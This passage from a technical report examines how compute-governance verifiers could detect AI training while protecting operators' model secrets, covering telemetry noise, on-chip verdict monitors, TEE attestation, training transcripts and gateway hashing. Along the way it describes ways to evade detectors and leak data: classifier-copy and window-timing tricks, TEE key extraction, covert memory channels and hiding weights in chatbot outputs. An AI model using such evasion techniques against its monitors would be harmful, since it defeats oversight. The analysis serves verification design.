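Accuracy rises again in the last row, so differences of two or three percentage points may be partly chance. Even the lowest rate is well above the rate ModelSpy uses to reconstruct layers.

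Other details in the paper suggest that a verifier could take readings much less often. The phases of a training step differed most clearly at frequencies below 200 hertz. In their extra check for optimizer updates, Gargiulo and Kulp smoothed the current over 20 milliseconds and looked for a dip. Fifty readings a second might preserve that dip while giving fewer than two readings per layer in the forward pass of the 169-billion-parameter example. But the check also used higher frequencies to tell an optimizer update from an idle chip, and they didn't test a detector at 50 readings a second.

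Gargiulo and Kulp's results also show that a detector can work without absolute levels, since their features ignore signal strength and their probe doesn't respond to steady current. Rahman and Tajdari dropped levels only from the step that separates training from inference, and they don't report that step's accuracy separately.

Removing levels would hide the average power and memory use that hint at a model's size. An observer could still tell the length of a step from the rhythm of the signal, whatever its strength. The operator would also have to remove the levels before sending the data.

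Neither group measured what the reduced data still revealed about the model. To find out, researchers could make the same recordings progressively coarser and fit two classifiers at each stage, one to detect training and one to identify the model. If identification failed much sooner than detection, some sampling rate would let a monitor detect training without identifying the model. Nobody has published such a comparison, so the claim that coarse telemetry protects an architecture is based on timing calculations.

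### Why fresh noise wears off

Suppose two designs differ by 5 watts in average power, and the operator adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 50 watts to every reading. A single reading reveals almost nothing about which design is running. But random errors partly cancel, and the error in an average of *n* readings is only 50 / √*n* watts. After 400 readings it is

50 / √400 = 2.5 watts.

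At one reading a second, this takes less than seven minutes. An observer who knows the usual power draw of both designs would then pick the right one about 84% of the time. After an hour, the observer would be right more than 99% of the time.

A 60-day run would reduce the error to about 0.02 watts. To keep it at 2.5 watts for that long, the operator would have to add about 5,700 watts of noise to each reading, about eight times the 700-watt rating of an H100. The rhythm of training also lasts as long as the run, so a patient verifier could recover it from very noisy data, but so could anyone trying to measure the length of a step.

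An operator could instead choose one random error at the start of a run and add it to every reading. Averaging over time can't remove a fixed error, but if each of 1,024 chips had its own error of about 50 watts, averaging over the chips would reduce it to 1.6 watts. The operator would therefore have to use the same error for the whole cluster. A fixed error also leaves the rhythm visible and distorts the reported total energy. For a chip that draws 700 watts, a 50-watt error changes that total by 7%, and a verifier might use the total to check a computing threshold.

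Measuring power at the wall adds errors that are partly fixed and partly random. Rahman and Tajdari compared the wall power of a desktop computer with its GPU's own readings. For undisguised workloads, the wall reading was about 76 watts higher and typically deviated from the trend by another 38 watts. Some of this error presumably came from the computer's other parts, whose activity depends on the workload, so an operator couldn't rely on it for protection.

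### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one participant's data. Let *D* and *D*′ be two collections of data that differ only in one participant's records. A procedure satisfies the definition for a number ε if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[result from *D* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from *D*′ is in *S*].

A small ε gives strong protection. With ε = 1, one participant's records can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

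The usual method is to add noise whose typical size is the largest change one participant could cause, divided by ε. Suppose a regulator publishes the average power per chip across 1,000 operators, each with a figure between 0 and 700 watts. One operator can change the average by at most 0.7 watts, so with ε = 1 the regulator needs noise of about 0.7 watts. In a report on a single operator, that operator can change the published figure by up to 700 watts, so the noise would have to be about 700 watts, which would make the report useless.

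Repeated reports weaken the protection. Under the simplest accounting rule, their ε values add up. A regulator that published the industry average every hour for 60 days, with ε = 1 each time, would reach a total ε of 1,440, which provides almost no privacy guarantee. Dividing a total ε of 1 equally among the reports would require 1,440 times as much noise in each.

More careful accounting reduces that problem, but it can't resolve the conflict between differential privacy and the verifier's purpose. Differential privacy makes a report look nearly the same whatever any one participant does, while a verifier wants to know what one participant is doing. The regulator could instead treat each chip as a participant, so that the noise hides the work of any single chip within a cluster. But every chip in a training run works on the same model, so the cluster's total would still reveal the model's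 approximate size. The noise would also hide a chip that trained in secret.

Differential privacy therefore works better for figures that a regulator publishes about the whole industry, such as the average energy use of training clusters. It could keep readers of those figures from learning much about any one company, though the regulator would still hold the original data unless the operators added the noise themselves.

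### Adding up encrypted readings

*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), the proposal mentioned earlier, describes a system that collects performance-counter readings from many GPU owners and shares them with chip designers. The researchers considered differential privacy but found that the noise spoiled the detailed distributions that chip designers need, so the system relies on encryption, anonymity and large numbers of users instead.

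Each GPU profiles one kernel in every 10,000 and sorts the readings into a histogram with 128 bins. For example, the histogram might record how often the memory was lightly, moderately or heavily used. The GPU's software encrypts each bin with a public key and sends the result through Tor, a network that conceals the sender's address. An aggregation server then combines the histograms of users who run the same application. It can do this without decrypting them, because the encryption method has the property

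Enc(*a*) × Enc(*b*) = Enc(*a* + *b*).

Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum. Only the chip designer has the decryption key, and the designer receives only totals. A hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, replaces the application's name.

McDougall and colleagues describe three guarantees. The server can't read the histograms, and neither the server nor the designer can tell which users contributed or recover the sequence of kernels in a private application. All three guarantees assume that both follow the procedure and don't collude. If they colluded, the designer could decrypt individual histograms, although Tor would still hide where they came from.

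The system adds very little overhead. Profiling one kernel in 10,000 slowed 154 test applications by 0.045% on average, although a few short ones slowed by up to 7%. Profiling one in 1,000 raised the average slowdown to 7.55%. The bins differed from complete profiles by an average of 1.12%. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs running up to 2,000 applications, the system covered more than 99% of the kernels within a day. A single server costing about $6,000 a year could handle the traffic.

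These figures are encouraging for a verifier that wants counter readings without the slowdown of full profiling. The privacy guarantees are much less suitable. They protect a user by mixing their histogram with those of other people who run the same application. A developer training a secret model is the only user of that application, so the combined histogram would contain only its own data, even if the readings came from 100,000 GPUs. The anonymity is also a problem, because a verifier has to know who is training.

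McDougall and colleagues also provide rare evidence of what a coarse report reveals. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they ran eight large language models in 311 configurations and made histograms of how busy the matrix units and the memory were at the same moment. Histograms discard the order of the readings, so when Llama-3-405B processed prompts in three bursts of 3.7, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds in one run, the histogram showed only that prompt processing took up 15.2% of the active time. A similar report on a training run would hide how long each step took.

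But the histograms still differed from model to model. While the models were reading prompts, the matrix units were typically 11% busy for GPT-OSS-20B and 64% busy for Llama-3-405B. The differences disappeared only when McDougall and colleagues pooled all eight models. They therefore favor reporting each model separately, because chip designers want to see the differences. An operator would prefer to hide them, but a verifier checking that operator would have only one or two models to pool. McDougall and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could identify a model or work out its size from its histogram.

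### Counters that are right only in the long run

In *TEEcorrelate*, Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues (2025) tried to make performance counters safe to share with a cloud provider that runs a customer's confidential work. Intel's TEEs for whole virtual machines hide the counters from the provider, so it can't use them to balance loads or spot malicious programs. AMD's leave them visible, so a malicious provider can interrupt the customer's program after every instruction, read the counters each time and work out secrets such as encryption keys.

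TEEcorrelate delays the readings and adds small errors to them. The processor keeps the true counts inside the protected region and updates the provider's copy only at the end of a window of, for example, a million instructions, so an attacker can't tell when in the window an event happened. Without the errors, an attacker who knows the program could predict the count for a window and subtract it from the reported count to find the part that depends on the secret. By repeating the measurement with windows that start at different points, the attacker could isolate single events.

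The processor therefore also lets the reported count run ahead of or behind the true count by a random amount. Weissteiner and colleagues guarantee that, with the recommended settings, the difference never exceeds 1,024 events. Errors don't accumulate, as they would if the processor added fresh noise to every increase. After a billion events, the reported total is still within 1,024 of the true count, or about 0.0001%.

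The protection against short attacks is strong. On a conference poster, Weissteiner and colleagues estimate that an attack on an encryption key would take 824.6 days instead of about seven minutes, and one on a lookup table 285.4 days instead of 0.58 seconds. Their figures for some attacks differ between published versions, but in every version, attacks that took seconds or minutes would take at least a day. They estimate an overhead of about 0.09%. These estimates are calculated for a hypothetical version of AMD's design, since no processor has these features yet.

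TEEcorrelate would protect a model's architecture much less than it protects an encryption key. A bit of a key affects only a handful of events, which a deviation of up to 1,024 can hide, but a model's dimensions affect billions of events and stay the same for the whole run. In the earlier example from the Wave tests, multiplying by one feed-forward matrix took about 33.6 million operations, so an error of 1,024 would change the count by 0.003%. The delay would blur the boundaries between small kernels, but an observer could still estimate the model's size from totals over many tokens, which TEEcorrelate preserves by design.

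Errors large enough to hide a model's size would also ruin the check. If the operator wants two models that differ in size by 20% to look alike, the counts must be uncertain by roughly that much, and a verifier could not tell whether the larger model broke a limit between the two.

TEEcorrelate might still be useful on GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode turns off all performance counters, so a verifier has no counts to check. A GPU that reported delayed and slightly altered counts could keep users' data safer than one with ordinary counters while giving a verifier accurate totals. NVIDIA would have to build this into the hardware or its protected software, and researchers would have to test it against attacks designed for GPUs.

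### When the operator disguises the model

An operator can also change the computation so that even perfect readings mislead an observer. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) rewrites an image network so that it gives the same answers but leaves a different trace. It can split a layer into smaller ones, duplicate some of a layer's channels, add zeros to a result, or insert a layer that changes nothing. It can also stop the software from merging small steps, or have it process the data in blocks of an unusual shape.

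The tool tries many combinations of these changes and keeps those that most confuse simulated attackers without exceeding a fixed slowdown. The attackers worked from exact counts of processing time, memory traffic and cache activity, and the best of them recovered undisguised layer sequences almost perfectly. With a 2% slowdown, the layer sequence they inferred for the small network ResNet-18 was wrong by the equivalent of 44 added, removed or changed layers. In a separate test, a disguise that slowed one layer by 2% led them to infer 207 input and 93 output channels instead of 64 and 128.

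Li and colleagues trained their simulated attackers only on undisguised networks. An attacker who knew about the tool could run it on thousands of networks and learn what the disguised versions look like. Rahman and Tajdari's training detector caught nearly all disguises once they had trained it on examples, and an attack on an architecture might improve in the same way. Li and colleagues also tested only inference, on two consumer GPUs.

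NeurObfuscator adds only 2% to the running time, so it can't greatly change the total amount of work. It can mislead an observer who measures individual layers, but an observer who estimates a model's size from its total arithmetic or energy would get nearly the same answer as before. The tool therefore protects against fast probes and detailed logs, which coarse reports already exclude, and does little about the leakage that remains in coarse reports.

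A verifier that depends on detailed readings could lose much more. NeurObfuscator changes processing time and memory traffic, and Wave uses similar measurements to check a model's size. Splitting a layer is one of NeurObfuscator's most effective ways to hide a model's structure, and Xu and colleagues tested Wave against almost the same technique. A verifier who saw a split layer could not easily tell whether the operator was protecting a secret or breaking a rule.

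Power smoothing creates a similar problem, but a regulator could hardly forbid it because operators use it to protect the electricity grid. The smoothing software described earlier, from *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, hides the training rhythm by filling the gaps in each step with useless arithmetic that can draw up to 800 watts. This arithmetic works only on data in the chip's registers, its smallest and fastest storage, and adds nothing to the load on the main memory. A verifier, or anyone trying to estimate the model's size, might therefore still find the rhythm in readings of memory activity.

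## Classifying on the chip and reporting only the verdict

Even a coarse report sends readings to the verifier. An operator would have less to fear if the readings stayed in the data centre and the verifier received only a verdict, such as "training" or "not training". But the verifier would then have to trust a result it can't recompute, from a machine that belongs to the company or state under inspection.

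### How the design would work

Rahman and Tajdari's detector could run in this way:

1. A small protected monitor, in the chip or next to it, reads the sensors once a second.
2. Every 30 seconds, it runs a classifier that both sides have agreed on.
3. It signs the verdict, the time and the chip's identity with a secret key stored in the hardware.
4. It deletes the readings, or locks them away for a short time in case of a dispute.
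5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the monitor is running the agreed software.

The computation is small, so the difficulty is making the result trustworthy. The detector has 400 decision trees. If each takes about 20 comparisons, a verdict needs about 8,000, which a very simple processor could do in far less than 30 seconds.

Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements for that. The first is a tamper-resistant read path, so that the operator can't alter the numbers the monitor receives. The second is an authenticated channel. The hardware has to sign each message and include a fresh number from the verifier, so that the operator can't record an innocent message and resend it later. The third is secure boot, which prevents a device from starting software without an approved signature. The monitor must also give the verifier an attestation, a signed statement by the hardware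 about which code it is running. Without one, the operator could install a classifier that always reports "inference".

Ordinary NVML readings meet none of these requirements. They pass through a library, a driver and an operating system, all of which the operator controls. The operator could replace the library with one that returns invented values, or replay readings from an hour of real inference while the chip trains. The detector's high accuracy would therefore hold for an operator under inspection only if someone builds the protected hardware.

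A cloud provider monitoring its customers is in a better position, because customers can't forge the readings it takes from the host machine. If the verifier trusts the provider, the provider could run the classifier on ordinary readings today and report only the verdicts.

### How much a verdict can reveal

Information theory puts two limits on what the verifier can learn. Let *X* be the architecture, *Y* the readings and *V* the verdicts calculated from them. If *I*(*X*; *V*) is the average number of bits that the verdicts reveal about the architecture, then

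*I*(*X*; *V*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

*I*(*X*; *V*) ≤ number of bits in *V*.

Processing the readings can't add information about the model, so the verdicts can't reveal more than the readings would have, unless the monitor has another source of information, such as access to the model's memory. A yes-or-no verdict also contains at most one bit, so the total information the verdicts can reveal depends on how often the monitor reports and for how many chips. This second limit holds for any classifier, including a malicious one.

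| Schedule | Maximum disclosure |
|---|---|
| Each of 1,000 chips, every 30 seconds | 2.88 million bits a day |
| Each of 1,000 chips, once a day | 1,000 bits a day |
| Whole site, once a day | 30 bits a month |
| Whole site, once a month | 1 bit a month |

An architecture takes surprisingly few bits to describe. Suppose a rival knows that a model has one of 128 possible layer counts, 64 widths and 32 head counts. That makes

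128 × 64 × 32 = 262,144 = 2¹⁸

combinations, so 18 bits are enough to pick one. A single chip that reports every 30 seconds could send them in nine minutes. A site that reports once a month would need a year and a half.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also recommends pass-or-fail results, because they make it hard for a verifier to extract secrets. It warns that tests that output kilobytes could leak algorithms or small amounts of data, while copying a large model's weights may take terabytes. But the whole list of dimensions takes only 18 bits, just over two bytes, so a limit that protects the weights very well could still let the list out.

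An honest classifier would reveal far less than the maximum, since a chip that trains for a week produces nearly the same verdict every time. The verifier could still count the flagged chips and the hours they ran, estimate the total arithmetic, and make the rough guess at model size described earlier.

The classifier's mistakes could also help identify a model. Suppose it wrongly flags 3% of the 30-second windows when a chip runs one inference model and 5% when it runs another. A chip produces 2,880 verdicts a day, so the first model would cause about 86 false flags and the second about 144. If the mistakes are independent, an observer who has measured both models could easily tell them apart. Reporting only one verdict a day would hide the difference.

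### Who may inspect the classifier

A dishonest verifier could use the channel's full capacity by supplying a classifier with a hidden routine that estimates the model's dimensions from the readings and encodes them in 18 agreed verdicts. At the false-positive rate Rahman and Tajdari measured, the classifier would make about 88,000 ordinary mistakes a day across 1,000 chips running inference, so nobody would notice a few more.

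The operator therefore has good reason to inspect the classifier when verdicts are frequent, and it also needs to check the rest of the message. A digital signature is often 512 bits long, and many signature methods use a random number in which a dishonest monitor could hide data. The operator could insist on a method that allows only one valid signature for each message. It should also require messages at fixed times, because a monitor could leak information by slightly delaying them.

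However, inspection makes cheating easier. In their last round of tests, Rahman and Tajdari let the simulated evader study the previous version of the classifier. One tactic was to run a copy of the classifier alongside the training job and switch to other work whenever the copy's estimate of the probability of training reached 30%. Another was to train for four seconds across the boundary between two of the classifier's five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. Such tactics escaped detection up to 94% of the time until Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on them.

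*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests disclosing some details and keeping others secret. The reporting schedule affects which details can safely stay secret. If a site sends one bit a month, even a malicious classifier can reveal only one bit a month, so the operator could accept a classifier it has never seen. With a verdict every 30 seconds, accepting an unseen classifier would be reckless. The verifier could then disclose the code but start the windows at random moments, which would defeat the four-second trick. Random starts wouldn't stop an evader who runs a copy of the classifier.

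A single verdict for many chips also has to tolerate some false flags, which could let a small secret training run go undetected. At the measured false-positive rate, about 31 of 1,000 inference chips would be falsely flagged at any moment, so a site that failed whenever one chip was flagged would always fail. Suppose the number of flagged chips rises from 31 to 46. The operator may have started training in secret on 16 chips, or it may have switched to an inference model that the classifier mistakes for training slightly more often. A single site verdict can't distinguish the two.

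### What follows a "training" verdict

Most AI companies routinely train models on their chips, so a "training" verdict matters only if the training would break a rule or contradict the operator's declaration. The difficult case is a chip that the operator declared for inference but the monitor flagged as training.

Most such flags may be false. If ten of 1,000 chips were training in secret, the detector would correctly flag about ten at any moment and wrongly flag about 30 of the others, so about three in four flags would be false.

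If each flag led to the release of readings, the operator would lose most of its protection. At the measured false-positive rate, an inference chip would be falsely flagged about 88 times a day. If the verifier could demand ten minutes of readings for each flag, and the flags were spread out, it would receive nearly 15 hours of readings from every chip every day, even if no violation had occurred.

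The alarm threshold is therefore part of the confidentiality agreement. The classifier calculates the probability that a workload is training, and whoever sets the threshold decides how high that probability must be to trigger a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms and a cloud company to prefer fewer. An operator would want the threshold fixed in advance, along with the number of consecutive flags needed to justify any further step.

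*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how a verifier could respond to ambiguous findings in stages. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then concentrate its ordinary checks on the suspicious chips or staff. If that failed, it could allow tests to output more than a pass or fail, or let more people examine the operator's declarations, starting with the operator's own employees. It would inspect the code directly only as a last step, because doing so gives up confidentiality. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, which would be very expensive.

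After a flag, and before any readings are released, the monitor could run a second, more demanding test inside the protected hardware and again send only the answer. For example, it could take faster power readings and look for the dip that marks an optimizer update. This would clear many false alarms while revealing only one more bit, though it would clear fewer if both tests misclassified the same workloads.

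An operator also needs a way to appeal, which requires evidence. Its own logs wouldn't help, because it could have forged them. If the monitor deletes its readings at once, nobody can show that a flag was wrong. The monitor could instead keep the last few days of readings encrypted and open them only if both sides agree. An examiner acceptable to both could study them on site and report a conclusion. A permanent commission of experts could hear appeals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that studies of arms-control treaties favour such a commission for settling ambiguous cases.

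In a cloud data centre, the company that owns the chip may not be the company whose model is at risk. A provider might release a customer's readings to clear itself of suspicion, so the customer should be told about the flag and be able to appeal before any release. The customer might also prefer not to contest the flag. If the rule only counts training towards a threshold, the customer could accept the flagged hours as training and keep the readings private.

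### The cost of checking on the chip

*ShadowScope* suggests that detailed monitoring inside a GPU need not add much overhead. The system, mentioned earlier, compares a program's performance counters with a recording of a known good run. Its software version reads the counters through NVIDIA's profiling interface. In one test, it caught an average of 96% of buffer-overflow attacks, in which an attacker overwrites memory to take control of a program, and wrongly flagged 9% of normal runs. The false-alarm rate reached 25% for a program made up of very short kernels, because the interface often collected fewer than 20 readings per kernel.

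The hardware version moves the whole comparison onto the chip. Each of the GPU's processing blocks gets its own counters, which send their totals to a single validator. The validator adds up the totals, compares the result with the stored reference, and can stop the program if the two differ too much. The counts don't have to pass through the host's software.

In simulation, this slowed programs by 0.4% to 9.2%, with an average of 4.6%, and enlarged the chip by about 0.03%. A small neural network slowed the most because the monitoring data competed with the program for memory and for the chip's internal connections. Large AI workloads also use memory heavily, so their slowdown could be closer to the top of the range.

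This is encouraging but limited evidence. The simulated chip was based on the GTX 480, a gaming GPU from 2010 with 15 processing blocks, whereas the newer V100 has 80. *ShadowScope* also assumes that the counters are trustworthy and that the attacker is a remote user without special privileges, but a verifier has to plan for an operator who owns the machine. *ShadowScope* checks whether a familiar program is running correctly, which is easier than recognising training in a program that nobody has recorded. A training monitor would need far fewer readings, though, and Rahman and Tajdari report that reading nine values a second doesn't measurably slow a GPU.

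Chip makers would still have to build the protected parts. NVIDIA's existing counters are a poor basis for this because, according to Ansari, they were designed for debugging and software can reach them through firmware interfaces. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Replacing older chips sooner would be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

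A separate device would avoid much of this delay. A verifier could attach a current probe to the supply cable, as Gargiulo and Kulp did, and put the classifier in a sealed box next to the server. Both sides could examine the design, and the operator could physically limit what the box can transmit. The verifier would lose the memory readings, but it would no longer depend on the chip maker for a read path. The verifier would need seals or cameras to show whether anyone had moved the probe to another cable.

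### How the protected hardware could fail

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the most widely available hardware for running a monitor out of the operator's reach. Gloria Z (2026) is fairly optimistic about them in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. She wrote the essay, which gives her own views, as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. She notes that companies already use TEEs to offer private AI services, so they have a commercial reason to fix faults in the technology. But she finds current TEEs too vulnerable for an international treaty.

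A TEE proves what it is running by hashing the software as it loads. The hardware signs the hash with a key that the chip maker has certified, and the verifier compares the hash with that of the agreed monitor. Gloria Z thinks the most likely failure is a hash that leaves something out. If the alarm threshold were in a settings file that the hash didn't cover, the operator could raise the threshold from 50% to 99.9% without changing the attestation.

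The certified key is another weak point. Anyone who can certify keys on the chip maker's behalf could produce valid attestations for any software without having a chip. A government might be able to force a chip maker in its own country to do this, so a rival government would have little reason to trust that company's signature.

Attestation also covers only one deployment. Gloria Z points out that an operator could run an approved, fully attested service in one virtual machine and start an unapproved one beside it. In her example, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs hides 1% of its computing power. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for each GPU, it would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that the institute has proposed, in

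10²⁴ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. A monitor that reads physical sensors has an advantage in this case. A board's power sensor measures everything running on the board, including the second virtual machine, although the verifier would still have to make sure that every chip had a monitor.

TEE.Fail, a physical attack that researchers published in October 2025, uses equipment placed between a server's processor and its memory to recover secret keys, including those used for attestation. An operator with such a key could sign "not training" verdicts for a chip that was training. Gloria Z considers this kind of key extraction relatively easy for a state that wanted to cheat on a treaty. Cloud companies usually rely on locked cages and cameras to prevent physical attacks, but these offer little protection when the operator under inspection owns the building.

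Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. For a monitor, that would mean physically checking the enclosures at random and replacing keys regularly, so that a stolen key soon became useless.

According to *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2026), the guarantees that Intel, AMD and ARM offer for their TEEs exclude leaks through the processor's cache and through page tables, which record where a program keeps its data. A host can use these leaks to follow a protected program's memory accesses. In one of the paper's experiments with protected virtual machines on AMD processors, code inside the protected region deliberately signalled to the host through its memory accesses and sent at least 497,000 bits a second.

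At that speed, sending 18 bits takes less than 40 microseconds. The official channel for 1,000 chips reporting every 30 seconds carries only about 33 bits a second. Limiting the size of the verdicts therefore gives little protection if the classifier's supplier and the host machine's owner can collude, as a regulator and a cloud provider might. The experiment used a CPU, and nobody has shown the same leak from a monitor on a GPU.

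An operator that owns the host already knows its own architecture, so the leak would reveal only the classifier's secrets, which could help the operator evade detection. The monitor could prevent some of this by making the same memory accesses regardless of the readings, for example by evaluating every branch of every tree. That would be impractical for most software, but a monitor with 30 seconds for each verdict could probably do it.

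### Confidential computing and large training runs

An operator may also want to put the model itself in a TEE to hide it from a cloud provider. Confidential computing is well established on CPUs but, according to Gloria Z, less mature on GPUs. She adds that the largest models need several GPUs even for inference, so the protection has to extend across all of them. The commercial services she examines run models for users but don't train them.

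It is less clear whether confidential computing can protect a large training run. Protecting a whole rack of GPUs wouldn't be enough, because a run on 10,000 chips in racks of 72 would fill about 139 racks. The racks would have to check one another's attestations and encrypt the results they exchange at every step. Whether any developer accepted this could depend on how much it slowed training.

Verdict reporting doesn't depend on solving this problem. The monitor needs protection from the operator, but the training job can run on the chip as usual because the monitor reads only the sensors. A developer that owns its data centre could therefore be monitored without using confidential computing for its model.

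For a cloud customer that does use confidential computing, NVIDIA advises switching telemetry off in confidential modes. Unless NVIDIA lets a protected monitor read the sensors, the customer would have to rely on a sealed sensor outside the chip, and anyone else who could reach the cable could still read the raw signal on it.

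## Commitments and proofs in place of telemetry

A verdict from a protected monitor is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produced it. An operator could instead keep a full record of its work and give the verifier a short code that commits the operator to the record's contents without revealing them. The verifier could later choose parts of the record to check. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a computation on hidden data produced the claimed result. Both methods can hide more than telemetry does, but they work best on computations that the operator has declared.

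### Fixing a record without showing it

A cryptographic commitment usually relies on a hash, the digital fingerprint described earlier. Suppose an operator writes "96 layers, width 12,100" and sends the verifier the hash of that text. The verifier can't work backwards from the hash to the text, and the operator can't find a different text with the same hash. If a dispute arises a year later, the operator hands over the text, and the verifier hashes it and compares the result with the original hash.

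This simple version has a flaw, because the verifier can guess the text. An earlier example had only 262,144 possible combinations of layers, width and heads. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bitcoin-mining chips compute about 200 trillion hashes a second. At that rate, trying all the combinations would take about a billionth of a second. The operator must therefore add a long random number to the text before hashing it and keep that number secret until it opens the commitment.

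An operator could commit to telemetry in the same way. One reading a second for 60 days comes to about 5.2 million readings. The operator can hash each reading with its own random number, then keep hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, would have 23 levels. To reveal one reading, the operator would supply that reading, its random number and 23 other hashes, and the other readings would stay hidden.

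A commitment stops the operator from changing its readings later, but it doesn't show that they were true. An operator that controls the sensor software can commit to false readings.

### Training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using commitments to check large training runs:

1. At random times, a chip's firmware pauses its work and copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It records a hash of the copy where the operator can't alter it.
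2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and regular checkpoints. It gives the verifier hashes of all of these.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, read the recorded hashes and look for tampering. The operator must match each hash to a transcript.
4. The verifier selects pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. A trusted computer starts from the earlier one, repeats the training steps in between, and compares the result with the later one.
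5. The same computer checks whether the training run obeyed the rule.

The trusted computer checks that the distance between the saved checkpoint *W* and the repeated checkpoint *W*′ is less than a small tolerance ε. It can't require an exact match because the same steps give slightly different results each time they run on real hardware.

In the earlier example, a 60-day run with 10-second steps has 518,400 steps. If the operator saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the checkpoints divide the run into about 518 segments and take up roughly 1,000 terabytes. If a tenth of the segments are false, repeating 22 randomly chosen segments would catch at least one false segment about 90% of the time and require about 4% of the original computation.

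Smaller runs require more chip inspections. Shavit considers an operator with 100,000 H100s and a year-long run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy about 4% of the chips. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run would hold one after a month. Each inspection would then have a 3.8% chance of finding evidence of the run, and about 60 inspections over the year would give a 90% chance of finding it. A run the size of GPT-3 would need about 24,300 inspections.

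The table shows who would see the model's architecture.

| Step | Who sees the architecture | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a snapshot | Operator | A hash |
| Saving the transcript | Operator | Hashes of settings, data and checkpoints |
| Inspecting a chip | Operator | Serial number, recorded hashes, signs of tampering |
| Repeating a segment | Operator and trusted computer | Pass or fail |
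| Checking the rule | Operator and trusted computer | Pass or fail |

The trusted computer would have no outside connection and no permanent storage. A neutral third party could run it, or the operator and the verifier could guard it together. Human inspectors would choose which segments to check but never see their contents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", so this part of the scheme may be the hardest to provide.

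The architecture could still leak in two places. First, the firmware has to identify which part of the memory holds the weights. Shavit suggests that a server trusted by the verifier could approve the operator's code in advance, but that code would contain the dimensions of the matrices. Second, anyone who timed the trusted computer as it repeated 1,000 steps on a known number of chips could work out the product of parameters and tokens, just as they could from the step times in a power log. This second leak is inferred from the arithmetic, and the operator could prevent it by having every check finish at a fixed time.

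Dishonest transcripts are a bigger problem for the verifier. Researchers have already found ways to fool earlier methods of checking training records. Shavit proposes that operators commit to their settings and data before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights a chip will record. Operators would also have to generate the starting weights from a short declared number. Otherwise, they could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the previous one ended. He leaves finding a provably secure method as an open problem.

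### Hashing the traffic at the data centre's edge

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording what enters and leaves the data centre instead of what each chip does. All traffic would pass through a gateway device that hashes it in groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would keep the original data. If the verifier later asked about a hash, the operator would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and check that it produced the same traffic.

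Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The operator gets a copy of everything sent to the verifier from a passive splitter on the fibre, and can confirm that only correct hashes leave. To block hidden messages, the gateway also overwrites the spare fields in each packet with random numbers that both sides help generate.

Customer traffic normally arrives encrypted. The gateway could sit just behind the point where the data centre decrypts it. It would then handle readable text but release only hashes. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway would hash the encrypted version, and the operator would store the keys so that the secure facility could read the data later.

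Here too, the verifier might recover hashed data by guessing it. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, and a model may have only about 200,000 tokens to choose from. If each hash covered one predictable message, the verifier could calculate every possible hash in advance and find the answers by matching. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one mining chip could recover a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

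Even safe hashes reveal how much traffic there is. If each hash covers 100 packets, the verifier can work out the number of packets by multiplying the number of hashes by 100. In the paper's example, 100,000 GPUs send out 200 million tokens a second, each in its own packet, so the hash count would show how many tokens the service was producing and when demand rose and fell. The gateway sends packets and hashes on a controlled schedule to stop hidden signalling. This blurs their exact timing, but the totals would remain visible unless the operator added dummy traffic.

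The traffic would rarely contain the architecture, because prompts and answers don't include a model's dimensions, and the code and weights cross the link only when the operator loads or removes them. The main cost to the operator is storage. For those 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 1,260 million gigabytes a year, or about €22.5 million in hard drives, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They have simulated parts of the design in software but haven't yet built the device.

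The gateway can't monitor computation that stays inside the data centre. An operator could train a secret model and then hide its weights in the small random variations of ordinary chatbot answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way even if the verifier recomputed the answers. At that rate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 million bits a second. At two bytes per weight, the 169-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would leak out in about 19 hours. Making the model's answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

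### Zero-knowledge proofs

The methods so far require the operator to show the data to a trusted computer if the verifier challenges the operator's claim. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. The operator commits to its weights and then proves, for example, that a model with those weights gave a particular answer. The verifier learns that the claim is true but nothing else about the weights.

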